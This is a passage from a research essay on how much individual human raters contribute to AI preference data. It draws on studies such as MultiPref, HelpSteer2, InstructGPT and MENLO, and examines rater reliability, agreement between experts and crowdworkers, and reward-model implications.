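If this curve also applies to human labels, a large difference in information can mean a small difference in results. In the pool of 100, using only the experts instead of everyone with ideal weights more than halves the information. At the top of Aouad and colleagues' range, losing that much data would forfeit only about a tenth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It would matter somewhat more in a small dataset. This makes the strong Newton claim easier to satisfy in practice, since a developer with plenty of data could drop the ordinary raters with little effect on results. However, dropping the experts could also have little effect,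 unless they were correcting errors that the other raters shared.

### Measuring a rater's value directly

A developer with records of who gave each label could run a removal test instead of assuming how reliable each rater is. In the unweighted pool, removing the ten experts would lose 4.15 of the 12.25 units, and removing the other ninety would lose 5.85. The two losses add up to only 10 units, so removal tests don't split the full total between the groups.

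*ARTICLE* (2024) is close to a real removal test, although its raters labelled online comments rather than pairs of responses. The researchers dropped raters whose labels were inconsistent and trained models on the rest. The models performed better despite having fewer labels. At one setting, the researchers kept about 70 percent of the raters and got better results than with an older method of scoring rater quality. The two methods flagged many of the same raters as unreliable, but not all, so whether some raters are kept depends on the method.

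The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the whole total among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. The experts in the unweighted pool add 6.4 units if they join first and 4.15 if they join second, so their Shapley value is about 5.3 units, or 43 percent of the total.

This takes three training runs with two groups and 2ⁿ − 1 with n contributors, or about 10³⁰ with 100 individual raters. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut for language models trained directly on preferences. They train one model on each source of data, so their nine sources needed nine runs instead of 511. They then add up the changes that each source makes to the log-probabilities of responses. In theory this gives the same result as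 training on the sources one after another. In their tests, the errors were at most twice the normal variation between repeated training runs.

The sources were parts of one dataset, divided by where the prompts came from, so the results don't measure the value of individual raters. A single rater's few hundred labels might also change a model by less than the variation between runs. The values depended partly on which reward model judged the results. Tamine and colleagues used three, and two of the sources stood out under only one of them.

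Influence functions estimate each label's effect without retraining, using a trusted set of comparisons. The faster version that Min and colleagues developed took about 11 hours to prepare for 100,000 labels and then 92 seconds to compute the estimates. People judged 47 of the 100 HH-RLHF labels it flagged to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

Adding up a rater's estimates would take little compute, but it would only approximate the effect of removing all of that rater's labels at once. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of trusted comparisons. When Min and colleagues looked for labels that favoured length, their detector scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With trusted comparisons from a different dataset, it scored 0.62. If experts supplied the trusted comparisons, raters would also score higher for sharing the experts' habits, including their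 mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published removal, Shapley or influence values for individual human raters of AI responses. Cao and colleagues' method, which they applied to MultiPref, comes closest because it learns each rater's reliability during training. It treats a label as more likely to be correct if the rater has been reliable so far and the model being trained agrees. Suppose the model gives A an 82 percent chance of being right and the rater picks B. If the rater's reliability is 0.90, the label has a 66 percent chance of being correct, but at 0.65 it has only a 29 percent chance. Cao and colleagues report clear gains on MultiPref from weighting labels this way, so the weights are useful, but a rater's value also depends on how many labels the rater gave and on which comparisons.

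## How unequal paid raters are

Whether a few raters supply most of the value depends on how much work each rater does and how reliable each one is. Developers have published some figures on workload but very little on individual raters' reliability.

### How developers divide the work

Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's early preference data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic invited US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour platform, then identified the most prolific and kept working with those whose conversations with the AI were sophisticated and varied. The project collected about 162,000 comparisons, so if the 80 percent share held throughout, the 20 workers made an average of around 6,500 each.

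Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check than choices. The 80 percent is therefore evidence only about quantity. Speed probably mattered too. Anthropic found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from Upwork freelancers, whom it could pay by the hour, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied most of the data.

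Other developers divided the work differently. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and chose them with a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). NVIDIA used about 1,000 raters in the United States for HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). The most informative recent figures are in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Community Alignment, a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The averages below are calculated from published totals, while the Community Alignment figure is a published median.

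| Dataset | Raters | Work per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | About 20 for 80% of the data | About 6,500 comparisons |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | About 800 prompts, each with 4 to 9 responses to rank |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 | About 73 ratings of single responses |
| MultiPref (2024) | 227 | About 184 comparisons |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) |

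The HelpSteer2 raters probably averaged more than 73 ratings each, since NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations. An average also can't show whether a few people did most of the rating.

The published figures for Community Alignment limit how concentrated the work could have been. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and nobody completed more than 249. Even if the most active 1 percent, or 36 people, had all reached that maximum, they would have completed at most about 16 percent of the conversations. By comparison, the most active 1 percent on Stack Overflow wrote half of the answers.

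Volunteers who label AI responses may behave more like Stack Overflow's users. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that a small number of very active users contributed a significant share of its volunteer-built dataset. Among paid raters, how concentrated the work is seems to depend mostly on the developer. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team relied on fewer than 20 people, while NVIDIA used more than 6,400 for HelpSteer3-Preference. We therefore can't infer much from the 20 crowdworkers of 2022 about how other developers divide the work.

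### What agreement rates imply about reliability

For evidence of quality, developers usually publish agreement rates. An agreement rate can be converted into reliability if each comparison has two possible answers, one of them is right, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

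which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each factor on the right is one rater's edge over guessing. Two raters who are each right 90 percent of the time have edges of 0.8, so they agree only 82 percent of the time.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons, so the product of their edges is 0.26. If both groups were equally reliable, each had an edge of 0.51 and a reliability of about 0.755. If the researchers' reliability was 0.90, the crowdworkers' was 0.66. The formula is symmetrical, so the same agreement rate would also fit a reliability of 0.90 for the crowdworkers and 0.66 for the researchers.

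With only 320 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58 to 68 percent. Bai and colleagues also suspect that these comparisons were unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if many of the crowdworkers' mistakes were random and cancelled out in training.

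InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which implies an average reliability of about 0.84. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time, which implies about 0.87. The test was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful responses, so it may have succeeded without raising agreement.

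These differences matter a great deal for the Newton view. In the pool of ten experts with a reliability of 0.90 and ninety other raters, the experts would supply about 40 percent of the value if the others' reliability were 0.66, 21 percent if it were 0.755 and 14 percent if it were 0.84. Anthropic's single agreement figure is compatible with either the 40 or the 21 percent share, depending on how reliable its researchers were.

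The conversion can also mislead when its assumptions fail. Shared biases raise agreement above what the raters' reliability would produce, while differences in taste lower it. Ties can also distort the estimate. Jha reports that the two experts on a comparison in MultiPref disagree 50.1 percent of the time, which the formula would convert to a reliability of about 0.5, no better than guessing. But in many of these disagreements, one expert may have seen no real difference between the responses while the other had a preference.

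Developers can also raise agreement by changing the data. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the weighted kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final dataset. NVIDIA and its vendor had clarified the guidelines, but they had also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others and dropped samples whose ratings differed widely. Zhang and colleagues put the high-disagreement samples back, compared raters on which response each had scored higher, and got 0.389. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the final 0.791 clearly reflects the filtering more than the reliability of a typical rater.

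Even under ideal conditions, an agreement rate gives only the average edge of a pool. The rate would be about 73 percent if every rater had a reliability of 0.84, or if three-quarters of the raters had a reliability of 0.95 and the rest guessed.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose labels were in the training data. This small difference is some evidence that the groups were interchangeable, but a few outstanding raters spread across the five groups would have produced much the same result.

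### How often raters repeat their own choices

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific to compare responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgments.

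They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences because they thought the slight ones were too inconsistent.

If each answer is an independent, imperfect reading of a stable preference, the agreement formula also applies to two answers from the same person. A repeat rate of 68 percent then implies a reliability of 0.80 with respect to the person's own preference. Reliability is about 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. These people had asked the questions themselves and knew them as well as anyone, so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

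With only ten participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the true overall rate could plausibly be below 60 or close to 80 percent. Participants could also call the responses about the same, so some changes may have been from a preference to a tie. Still, if people agree with themselves only about two-thirds of the time on some kinds of comparison, agreement of 63 or 73 percent between different people looks less like evidence of incompetence.

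### Estimating reliability one rater at a time

To find out whether a few raters are much better or worse than the rest, researchers need labels they can trace to individuals. Cao and colleagues used MultiPref's records to estimate the reliability of each of its 227 raters. Their method, RE-PO, alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and how reliable each rater is, while training a language model on the labels. It does this without an answer key.

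The method first gives every rater the same starting reliability, such as 0.90, then calculates the probability that each label in a small batch is correct. As in the earlier example, if a rater at 0.90 contradicts a model that is 82 percent confident, the label has a 66 percent chance of being correct. If the rater agrees with the model, the chance is about 98 percent. Suppose a rater gives one label of each kind.

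Training uses these probabilities as weights. The doubtful label counts 66 percent towards the response the rater chose and 34 percent towards the other. If a label's probability falls below half, training favours the response the rater rejected.

The method then averages those probabilities, which gives 0.82 in this batch. It moves the rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards that average, from 0.90 to about 0.89. The next batch uses the updated model and reliabilities, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

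Cao and colleagues prove that a full-data version of this procedure finds each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already perfectly accurate. They also tested the practical version by treating GPT-4o's labels as correct and adding errors to copies of a dataset. The estimates closely followed the true error rates, including when one simulated rater got steadily worse and the other stayed the same. But real raters' mistakes are more likely than these artificial errors to follow a pattern.

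On MultiPref, most of the 227 raters ended up with an estimated reliability close to 1, but a tail of raters had clearly lower estimates. This pattern held for both language models and for starting values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so it is fairly solid evidence that some raters' labels fit badly with the rest. The main group's exact reliability is less certain, because its estimates moved closer to 1 as the starting value increased. A rater who appears in only ten batches also keeps about a third of the starting value, so some raters may be near the top only because they gave few labels.

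### A few bad raters or a few brilliant ones?

If most raters have a reliability close to 1, nobody can be far above them. The distribution that RE-PO found therefore looks more like a competent majority with a few poor raters than an ordinary majority with a few brilliant ones. Suppose nine-tenths of raters have a reliability of 0.95 and the rest 0.60. The good raters would supply over 99 percent of the value, so a developer could drop the others and lose almost none of it. But this would be nothing like the Newton hypothesis, because the good raters would be 90 percent of the people.

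A second method produced a different distribution for the same raters. Huang and colleagues allowed for three answers (A, B or a tie) and estimated how often each rater correctly identifies each one, using only the votes and no language model. The scores formed a rough bell curve around 0.646, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. There was again a tail of poor raters, with scores below 0.4, but the researchers found that most had given too few labels for a stable estimate.

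These scores look much worse than RE-PO's, partly because random guessing among three answers scores about one-third, rather than the one-half expected with two. If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the average of 0.646 becomes 0.47, roughly the same as for a rater with a reliability of 0.73 on a two-way choice.

If raters' scores follow a bell curve, the best raters could supply a somewhat larger share of the value. Suppose the top tenth average 0.80 on this scale and the others average 0.63. If all raters do the same amount of work, the top tenth would supply about 22 percent of the value, which is about twice their share of the labels but far from most of the value. Their true share may be smaller, since some of the raters with high scores were probably lucky.

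So the two methods give different answers on whether MultiPref has a distinct group of bad raters, but neither shows a small group far better than the rest. Poor raters can still affect the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

A cleaner test of individual skill would use comparisons in which the better response is known in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close, because it deliberately made one output in each pair better. Results varied substantially between raters, but preference labels identified quality better than rubric scores did at every level of rater experience. But the better outputs were also usually longer, so a rater who just preferred longer outputs would have looked skilled.

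### Does it help to trust some raters less?

RE-PO's weights improved the language models trained on MultiPref. Cao and colleagues tested them with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares their responses with a reference model's. After a correction for response length, a Llama 3 model won 41.1 percent of comparisons when trained with RE-PO, up from 36.7 percent with ordinary direct preference optimisation. A Mistral model rose from 28.8 to 31.8 percent. The gains were similar with a different language model as the judge.

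RE-PO also helped on datasets with no information about raters. It treated all the labels in those datasets as the work of one person, so it could give less weight to individual labels but not to individual raters. The length-corrected win rate still rose by 3.3 points for Llama 3 and 7.0 for Mistral, compared with 4.4 and 3.0 on MultiPref. Most of the gain on MultiPref may therefore come from giving less weight to particular labels, whoever made them, rather than to bad raters. Repeating the MultiPref experiment with all 227 raters treated as one would show how much the raters' identities add.

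Huang and colleagues' method, which also takes reliability into account, raised a Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on the same test from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. But it classed 29 percent of MultiPref's comparisons as ties and left them out of training, whereas a simple vote classed 12 percent as ties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out contested comparisons.

### When the best rater looks unreliable

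The main weakness of RE-PO's estimates is that they measure agreement with the model's developing preferences, so they can't distinguish a rater who is often wrong from one who is often right when the model is wrong.

Suppose an expert never makes a mistake, and the model ranks the worse response higher on a third of the pairs she judges. On every pair, the model gives the response it ranks higher an 82 percent chance of being better. If the model never changed, the expert's estimated reliability would settle at about 0.76, while a rater who made exactly the same mistakes as the model would end up at 1.

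In practice the model does change, and the expert's labels may help to correct it. But if most other raters share the model's mistakes, their labels will reinforce them. The starting model isn't neutral either, because Cao and colleagues used language models already trained to follow instructions. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

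Huang and colleagues' method avoids this dependence on a model but, like other methods that rely on votes, it can mark down an expert who disagrees with a mistaken majority. So neither method is well suited to finding a minority of excellent raters who often disagree with everyone else. The absence of an elite from their results is much weaker evidence against the Newton view than it would be if the researchers had scored the raters against known answers.

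Both methods also give each rater a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that this kind of score is the same in every context. A programmer who judges code very well and poems badly would get a middling score, and a dataset could contain many such specialists without any rater standing out overall.

### One dataset with 227 raters

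Both sets of individual estimates come from the same MultiPref raters, so they are not independent evidence. Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the RLHF process, and public datasets often leave out the information needed for this kind of analysis.

Zhang and colleagues released HelpSteer2's individual annotations without rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one rater. The six resulting "raters" had scores from 0.479 to 0.699. About 1,000 people worked on the dataset, so each position presumably mixes labels from many of them. NVIDIA also added raters when the first three disagreed strongly, so the later positions probably contain harder cases. The differences between the six scores are therefore weak evidence of how much individual people differ.

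The missing records of who gave each annotation probably exist. NVIDIA's vendor removed the annotations of people who consistently disagreed with other raters, and it needed those records to do so.

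## What happens when experts and crowdworkers judge the same comparisons

When experts and crowdworkers label the same pairs of responses, differences in the prompts can't explain why their labels differ. MultiPref has two labels from each group on every comparison, and Jha used it in *Whose Gold?* to measure how often the groups disagree. Jha also used human judgements from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Both the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited voted on 292 items. MT-Bench therefore shows how much two knowledgeable groups can differ, since neither group consists of ordinary raters.

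### How often the groups disagree

Jha reduced each label to A, B or a tie and looked for a majority in each group. When a group's two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the main analysis keeps only the comparisons on which the two raters within each group agreed. That leaves 27.6 percent of the MultiPref data.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Experts and crowdworkers | Benchmark authors and recruited experts |
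| Comparisons with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on about one comparison in eleven. On another 14.4 percent, one group called a tie and the other had a preference.

Jha regards 9.2 percent as a minimum, because comparisons on which everyone in a group agrees are probably easier than the rest. Including the rest requires a rule for pairs of raters who split, and the result depends mostly on that rule. If every split counts as a tie, the groups choose opposite winners on the same 265 or so comparisons as before, which are 2.5 percent of all 10,461. If a split counts as a vote for A whenever either rater chose A, they choose opposite winners on 29.8 percent. But that rule creates many of the reversals, because it turns splits into votes for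 A although MultiPref's labels favour B overall, by 1.78 to 1.

### How much of this is chance?

Two pairs of people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. Jha doesn't estimate how often, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, and each rater chooses the better response with probability two-thirds, the worse one with probability one-sixth and a tie with probability one-sixth. Any two raters will then disagree half the time, as MultiPref's experts do. When the members of each pair agree with each other, the two pairs will give different labels 20.4 percent of the time and choose opposite winners 9.9 percent of the time. Jha's figures are 23.6 and 9.2 percent.

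This assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose that 90 percent of raters choose the better response on a third of the comparisons and 40 percent choose it on the rest, with the remaining raters split evenly between the other two options. Two raters still disagree half the time, but the chance figures fall to about 17 and 7 percent. Chance therefore probably accounts for most of the disagreement between the groups, and the real difference may be only a few percentage points.

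Anyone with the data could properly test whether expertise makes a difference by shuffling the "expert" and "crowdworker" tags among the four labels on each comparison. If two raters chose A and two chose B, one of the three ways to divide them into pairs puts the two A voters together. If expertise made no difference, the groups would therefore choose opposite winners in about a third of these evenly split comparisons. A much larger share would be evidence that experts and crowdworkers judge differently.

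The MT-Bench result also suggests caution. Its two knowledgeable groups disagreed with each other more often than MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, although the prompts and models were different and the sample is small.

### Why the rankings still match

Jha next ranked six language models by how often each won its comparisons, and the experts' labels produced the same order as the crowdworkers'. In MT-Bench, which used six other models, the authors and the recruited experts also produced identical rankings.

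In MultiPref, the models' win rates differed between experts and crowdworkers by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the groups were interchangeable and all labels were independent, sampling would typically move a win rate by only about one point. So the groups probably differed slightly in which models they favoured, but not enough to change the models' ranking.

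The order might easily have changed. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, the order changed in 28 percent of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the order would have an 86 percent chance of changing, and with twenty it would almost certainly change.

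A ranking can also stay the same when many of the labels differ. Suppose experts and crowdworkers judge the same 1,000 comparisons between models X and Y and choose opposite winners in 90 of them. If the crowdworkers prefer X in 45 of those and Y in the other 45, each model has the same win rate with both groups. But a reward model trains on each comparison separately, so expert and crowdworker labels would push its scores in opposite directions on those 90.

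The 90 disagreements matter little if they follow no pattern, because random errors tend to cancel out over similar pairs. But suppose the crowdworkers chose the longer response in all 90 cases and the experts chose the more accurate one. If X and Y wrote the longer response equally often, both groups would still rank the models the same way. A reward model is trained on the text of the responses, though, so it could learn to favour length from the crowdworkers and accuracy from the experts. Two groups can therefore produce the same ranking but different reward models when their disagreements depend on what the responses say or how they look, but not on which model wrote them.

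Jha expects reward-model training to absorb the groups' disagreements for this reason, but did not test it.

### AI judges agree more with the crowd

Jha did test another use of individual labels, which is checking AI judges, language models that compare responses. Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha had three judges label a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The agreement figures below include only comparisons on which the judge gave the same answer both times.

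| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Difference (points) | Reversed its choice when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Each difference is statistically significant, though Gemma's only barely. When Jha included the comparisons on which the judges were inconsistent, the differences shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could have been chance. The judges probably do lean towards the crowdworkers, but the effect is small compared with that of swapping the order of the responses.

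It is unclear why the judges lean toward the crowdworkers. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but that should have made the lean largest for the most consistent judge, and it was smallest there. Jha now suggests that the judges' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, which nobody outside those companies can check. Another possibility is that MultiPref's crowdworkers split less often than its experts, which would make their majority easier for any judge to match.

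Whatever the cause, a developer who checks an AI judge only against crowdworkers may overestimate how well it would agree with experts. And if AI judges do agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, their labels won't substitute for expert opinion.

### Trained raters in 47 languages

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset, made at Meta, of ratings of how natural AI responses sound to native speakers of 47 language varieties. At least three raters from an outside vendor scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. For 43 of the varieties, Meta also hired an expert to give reference scores for some of the responses. As a quality check, the researchers compared the two sets of scores to find mistakes and blind spots, and they treated the expert's score as correct wherever they had one.

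The researchers don't report how often the experts and vendor raters disagreed or how many errors the comparison caught, though those figures would have been strong evidence. They do report high agreement among raters, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They also trained AI judges on the data. The best one correctly predicted which response people had scored higher, or that they had tied, 62.6 percent of the time, up from 56.3 percent before training. The training labels mixed experts' scores with averages of the vendor raters' scores, so the improvement can't be credited to either group. For a smaller judge, training raised accuracy on local tone from 60.5 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy on local facts fell from 42.9 to 38.9 percent. A low score doesn't identify the specific error in a response, such as a wrong fact about a Danish holiday.

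The experts in MENLO may not have known much more than the vendor raters. Both groups had to prove they were fluent, and the vendor recruited people from the right region where it could. The experts also had a half-hour interview, but much of the difference between the groups was in training, with experts getting two or three live question sessions a week and vendor raters getting one.

Training and clear instructions seem to help raters agree. In a pilot covering five languages that the researchers speak, even they struggled to agree about local tone. After they rewrote the prompts and guidelines and introduced a new labelling tool, the share of scores within one point of each other rose from 75 to 84 percent in those languages, although it fell in Italian. Developers who want more consistent labels might therefore try better instructions before paying for more expertise.

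### Writers and general readers

The clearest gap between experts and ordinary raters is in creative writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. AI models did the same task. The writers and 131 college-educated lay readers from Prolific then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

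*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger version with 516 lay readers, about 20 per pair. The preferences in the table come from the smaller version, and the agreement figures come from the larger one. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance.

| AI text and question | Experts preferred the human text | Lay readers preferred the human text | Kappa among experts | Kappa among lay readers |
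|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, closeness to author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The prompted models saw 20 excerpts by the author. The fine-tuned ones had trained on the author's complete works.

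When judging the quality of prompted AI writing, the expert majority chose the human text in 58 more of the 150 pairs than the lay majority did, so the two majorities must have disagreed on at least 58 pairs. That is far more disagreement than MultiPref found between experts and crowdworkers, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. The experts agreed moderately well with each other, while the lay readers hardly agreed at all.

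Adding more lay readers to make up for weak agreement didn't bring them closer to the experts here. With about 20 lay readers per pair, they still favoured the AI text on quality (odds ratio 1.82, 95 percent confidence interval 1.53 to 2.15), a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The extra readers only gave a more precise estimate of lay preference, which still differed from the experts' preference.

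The experts' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because they had studied in similar programmes and may have learned the same taste there. Their judgement is probably the better guide for an AI model that helps novelists, but the lay readers' may be better for one that writes stories for the general public. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with the same split. AI writing beat human writing in two studies with average readers and lost in two with literary experts.

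### How much doctors agree

Doctors often disagree about which medical answer is better, even though such answers can be plainly wrong. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians judged the same 18 pairs of answers from medical AI systems, choosing one or calling a tie. Two physicians agreed 59.6 percent of the time on average (95 percent interval, 46.0 to 73.8), and all six made the same choice on only four pairs. The two senior physicians agreed with each other no more often than the others did, though this comparison is based on at most 18 pairs. The study had no lay group, so it shows only that one doctor's label is an unreliable standard for judging other people's labels.

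Some of this disagreement concerns values that medical training doesn't settle, such as whether a patient's wishes should outweigh a small health benefit. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 cases in which medical values conflict. Pairs of physicians made the same decision in 38 to 82 percent of the cases, and the overall kappa was only 0.244.

Experts agree with each other much more on some narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored specific features of emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, although these could plausibly be as low as 0.58 and 0.39.

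*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same AI answers to the kind of questions patients ask. For ChatGPT, laypeople found the answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete harder to understand. For Gemini, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians thought more accurate. The sample is tiny, and the two groups rated different qualities, so the results can't show how often they would have chosen different answers. But the ChatGPT result suggests one way their choices could differ, since someone who wants a clear answer may choose the less accurate one without judging its accuracy.

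Even a doctor's preference may not capture what the doctor knows about safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between AI responses, which they also scored for accuracy and harmlessness, and concludes that preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. If so, a developer who hires doctors and asks only which response is better may be wasting much of their expertise.

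### Experts who change their minds

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts with backgrounds in language technology or the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 percent rose by one point and 25 percent fell by one point.

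No score moved by more than a point, so these results are less dramatic than they sound. The researchers don't give the sample size, but all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there could be as few as eight scores. The study also had no lay group, so its results don't show whether ordinary people would have been more or less consistent.

The researchers also tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. Before any training, the model exactly matched the expert's score between 2 and 34 percent of the time, depending on the expert. A reward model trained on one expert's scores might therefore learn something quite different from one trained on another's. Results also varied by question. With a method that edits a small part of the model, it matched 36 percent of scores for technical validity but only 4 percent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think the hardest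 questions depend on outside knowledge or values. That is plausible, but market size also depends on outside knowledge and was among the easiest.

They then gave the model the criteria each expert claimed to use. This lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and raised it slightly for one. Experts may be unable to put much of their judgement into words, or they may have invented reasons when they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. The lower accuracy could also reflect a weakness in the editing method or in the fairly small model. But if experts can't explain how they judge, a developer can't get the full benefit of their skill by having them write instructions for crowdworkers.

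### Errors, values or time

Experts may choose differently from crowdworkers because they notice errors that crowdworkers miss, because they value different things, or because they take more time. If crowdworkers miss errors, the developer needs experts or better fact-checking tools. If the two groups have different values, the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn. If experts take more time, paying crowdworkers to slow down may be cheaper than hiring experts.

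Two simple experiments would help separate these explanations, but none of these studies ran either one. A researcher could show ordinary raters the flaw that an expert noticed and ask them to choose again. Raters who had missed the flaw should switch, while those who don't care about it should keep their original choice. The researcher could also give experts and ordinary raters the same amount of time and see whether the gap between them closes.

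The writing experiments come closest to showing why experts and lay readers choose differently, because both groups had to explain their choices. Lay readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. This suggests that the two groups value different things, but people's explanations are an imperfect guide to their reasons. After learning that they had chosen AI writing, one expert admitted they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

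Fine-tuning cut the gap between the groups on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. An AI-detection program classified 97 percent of the prompted texts as AI writing but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the experts disliked the prompted texts partly because of their clichés, so the experts were reacting to something specific in the writing. Lay readers may not have noticed the clichés, or may not have minded them. Either way, a cliché is less clearly an error than a wrong drug dose is, so it's hard to say whether the groups differed over errors or values.

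Time spent on the task is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between experts and lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded lay readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but properly reading two excerpts of up to 450 words each would usually take minutes. Experts' explanations averaged 126 words and lay readers' averaged 79, so experts may have spent longer on the task. If each group worked at about the same pace on both kinds of AI text, time alone can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. But experts may have needed the extra time to notice the clichés.

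The medical studies separate the explanations less well. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* scored accuracy and harmlessness separately from their preferences, so a researcher can check whether they preferred responses they had scored as flawed. Adding a lay group would show whether ordinary people miss those flaws or accept them. MENLO gave both its groups the same detailed criteria, which should reduce disagreement caused by different values, so the disagreements that remained would be worth examining. MultiPref already includes raters' reasons and the time they took, so someone could compare experts and crowdworkers who spent equally long on the same pair, which Jha did not do.

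### The missing reward-model test

None of these studies trained one reward model on experts' labels and another on the same number of crowdworkers' labels, then tested both against a neutral standard. MultiPref would allow this comparison because it has equal numbers of labels from each group.

The result would depend heavily on the standard used to test the reward models. New labels from either group would unfairly favour the model trained on that group's labels. Questions with answers that software can check would be fairer, but they would test only correctness. There may be no neutral standard for tone or writing quality, in which case the researchers would have to report how well each model predicts each group's labels.

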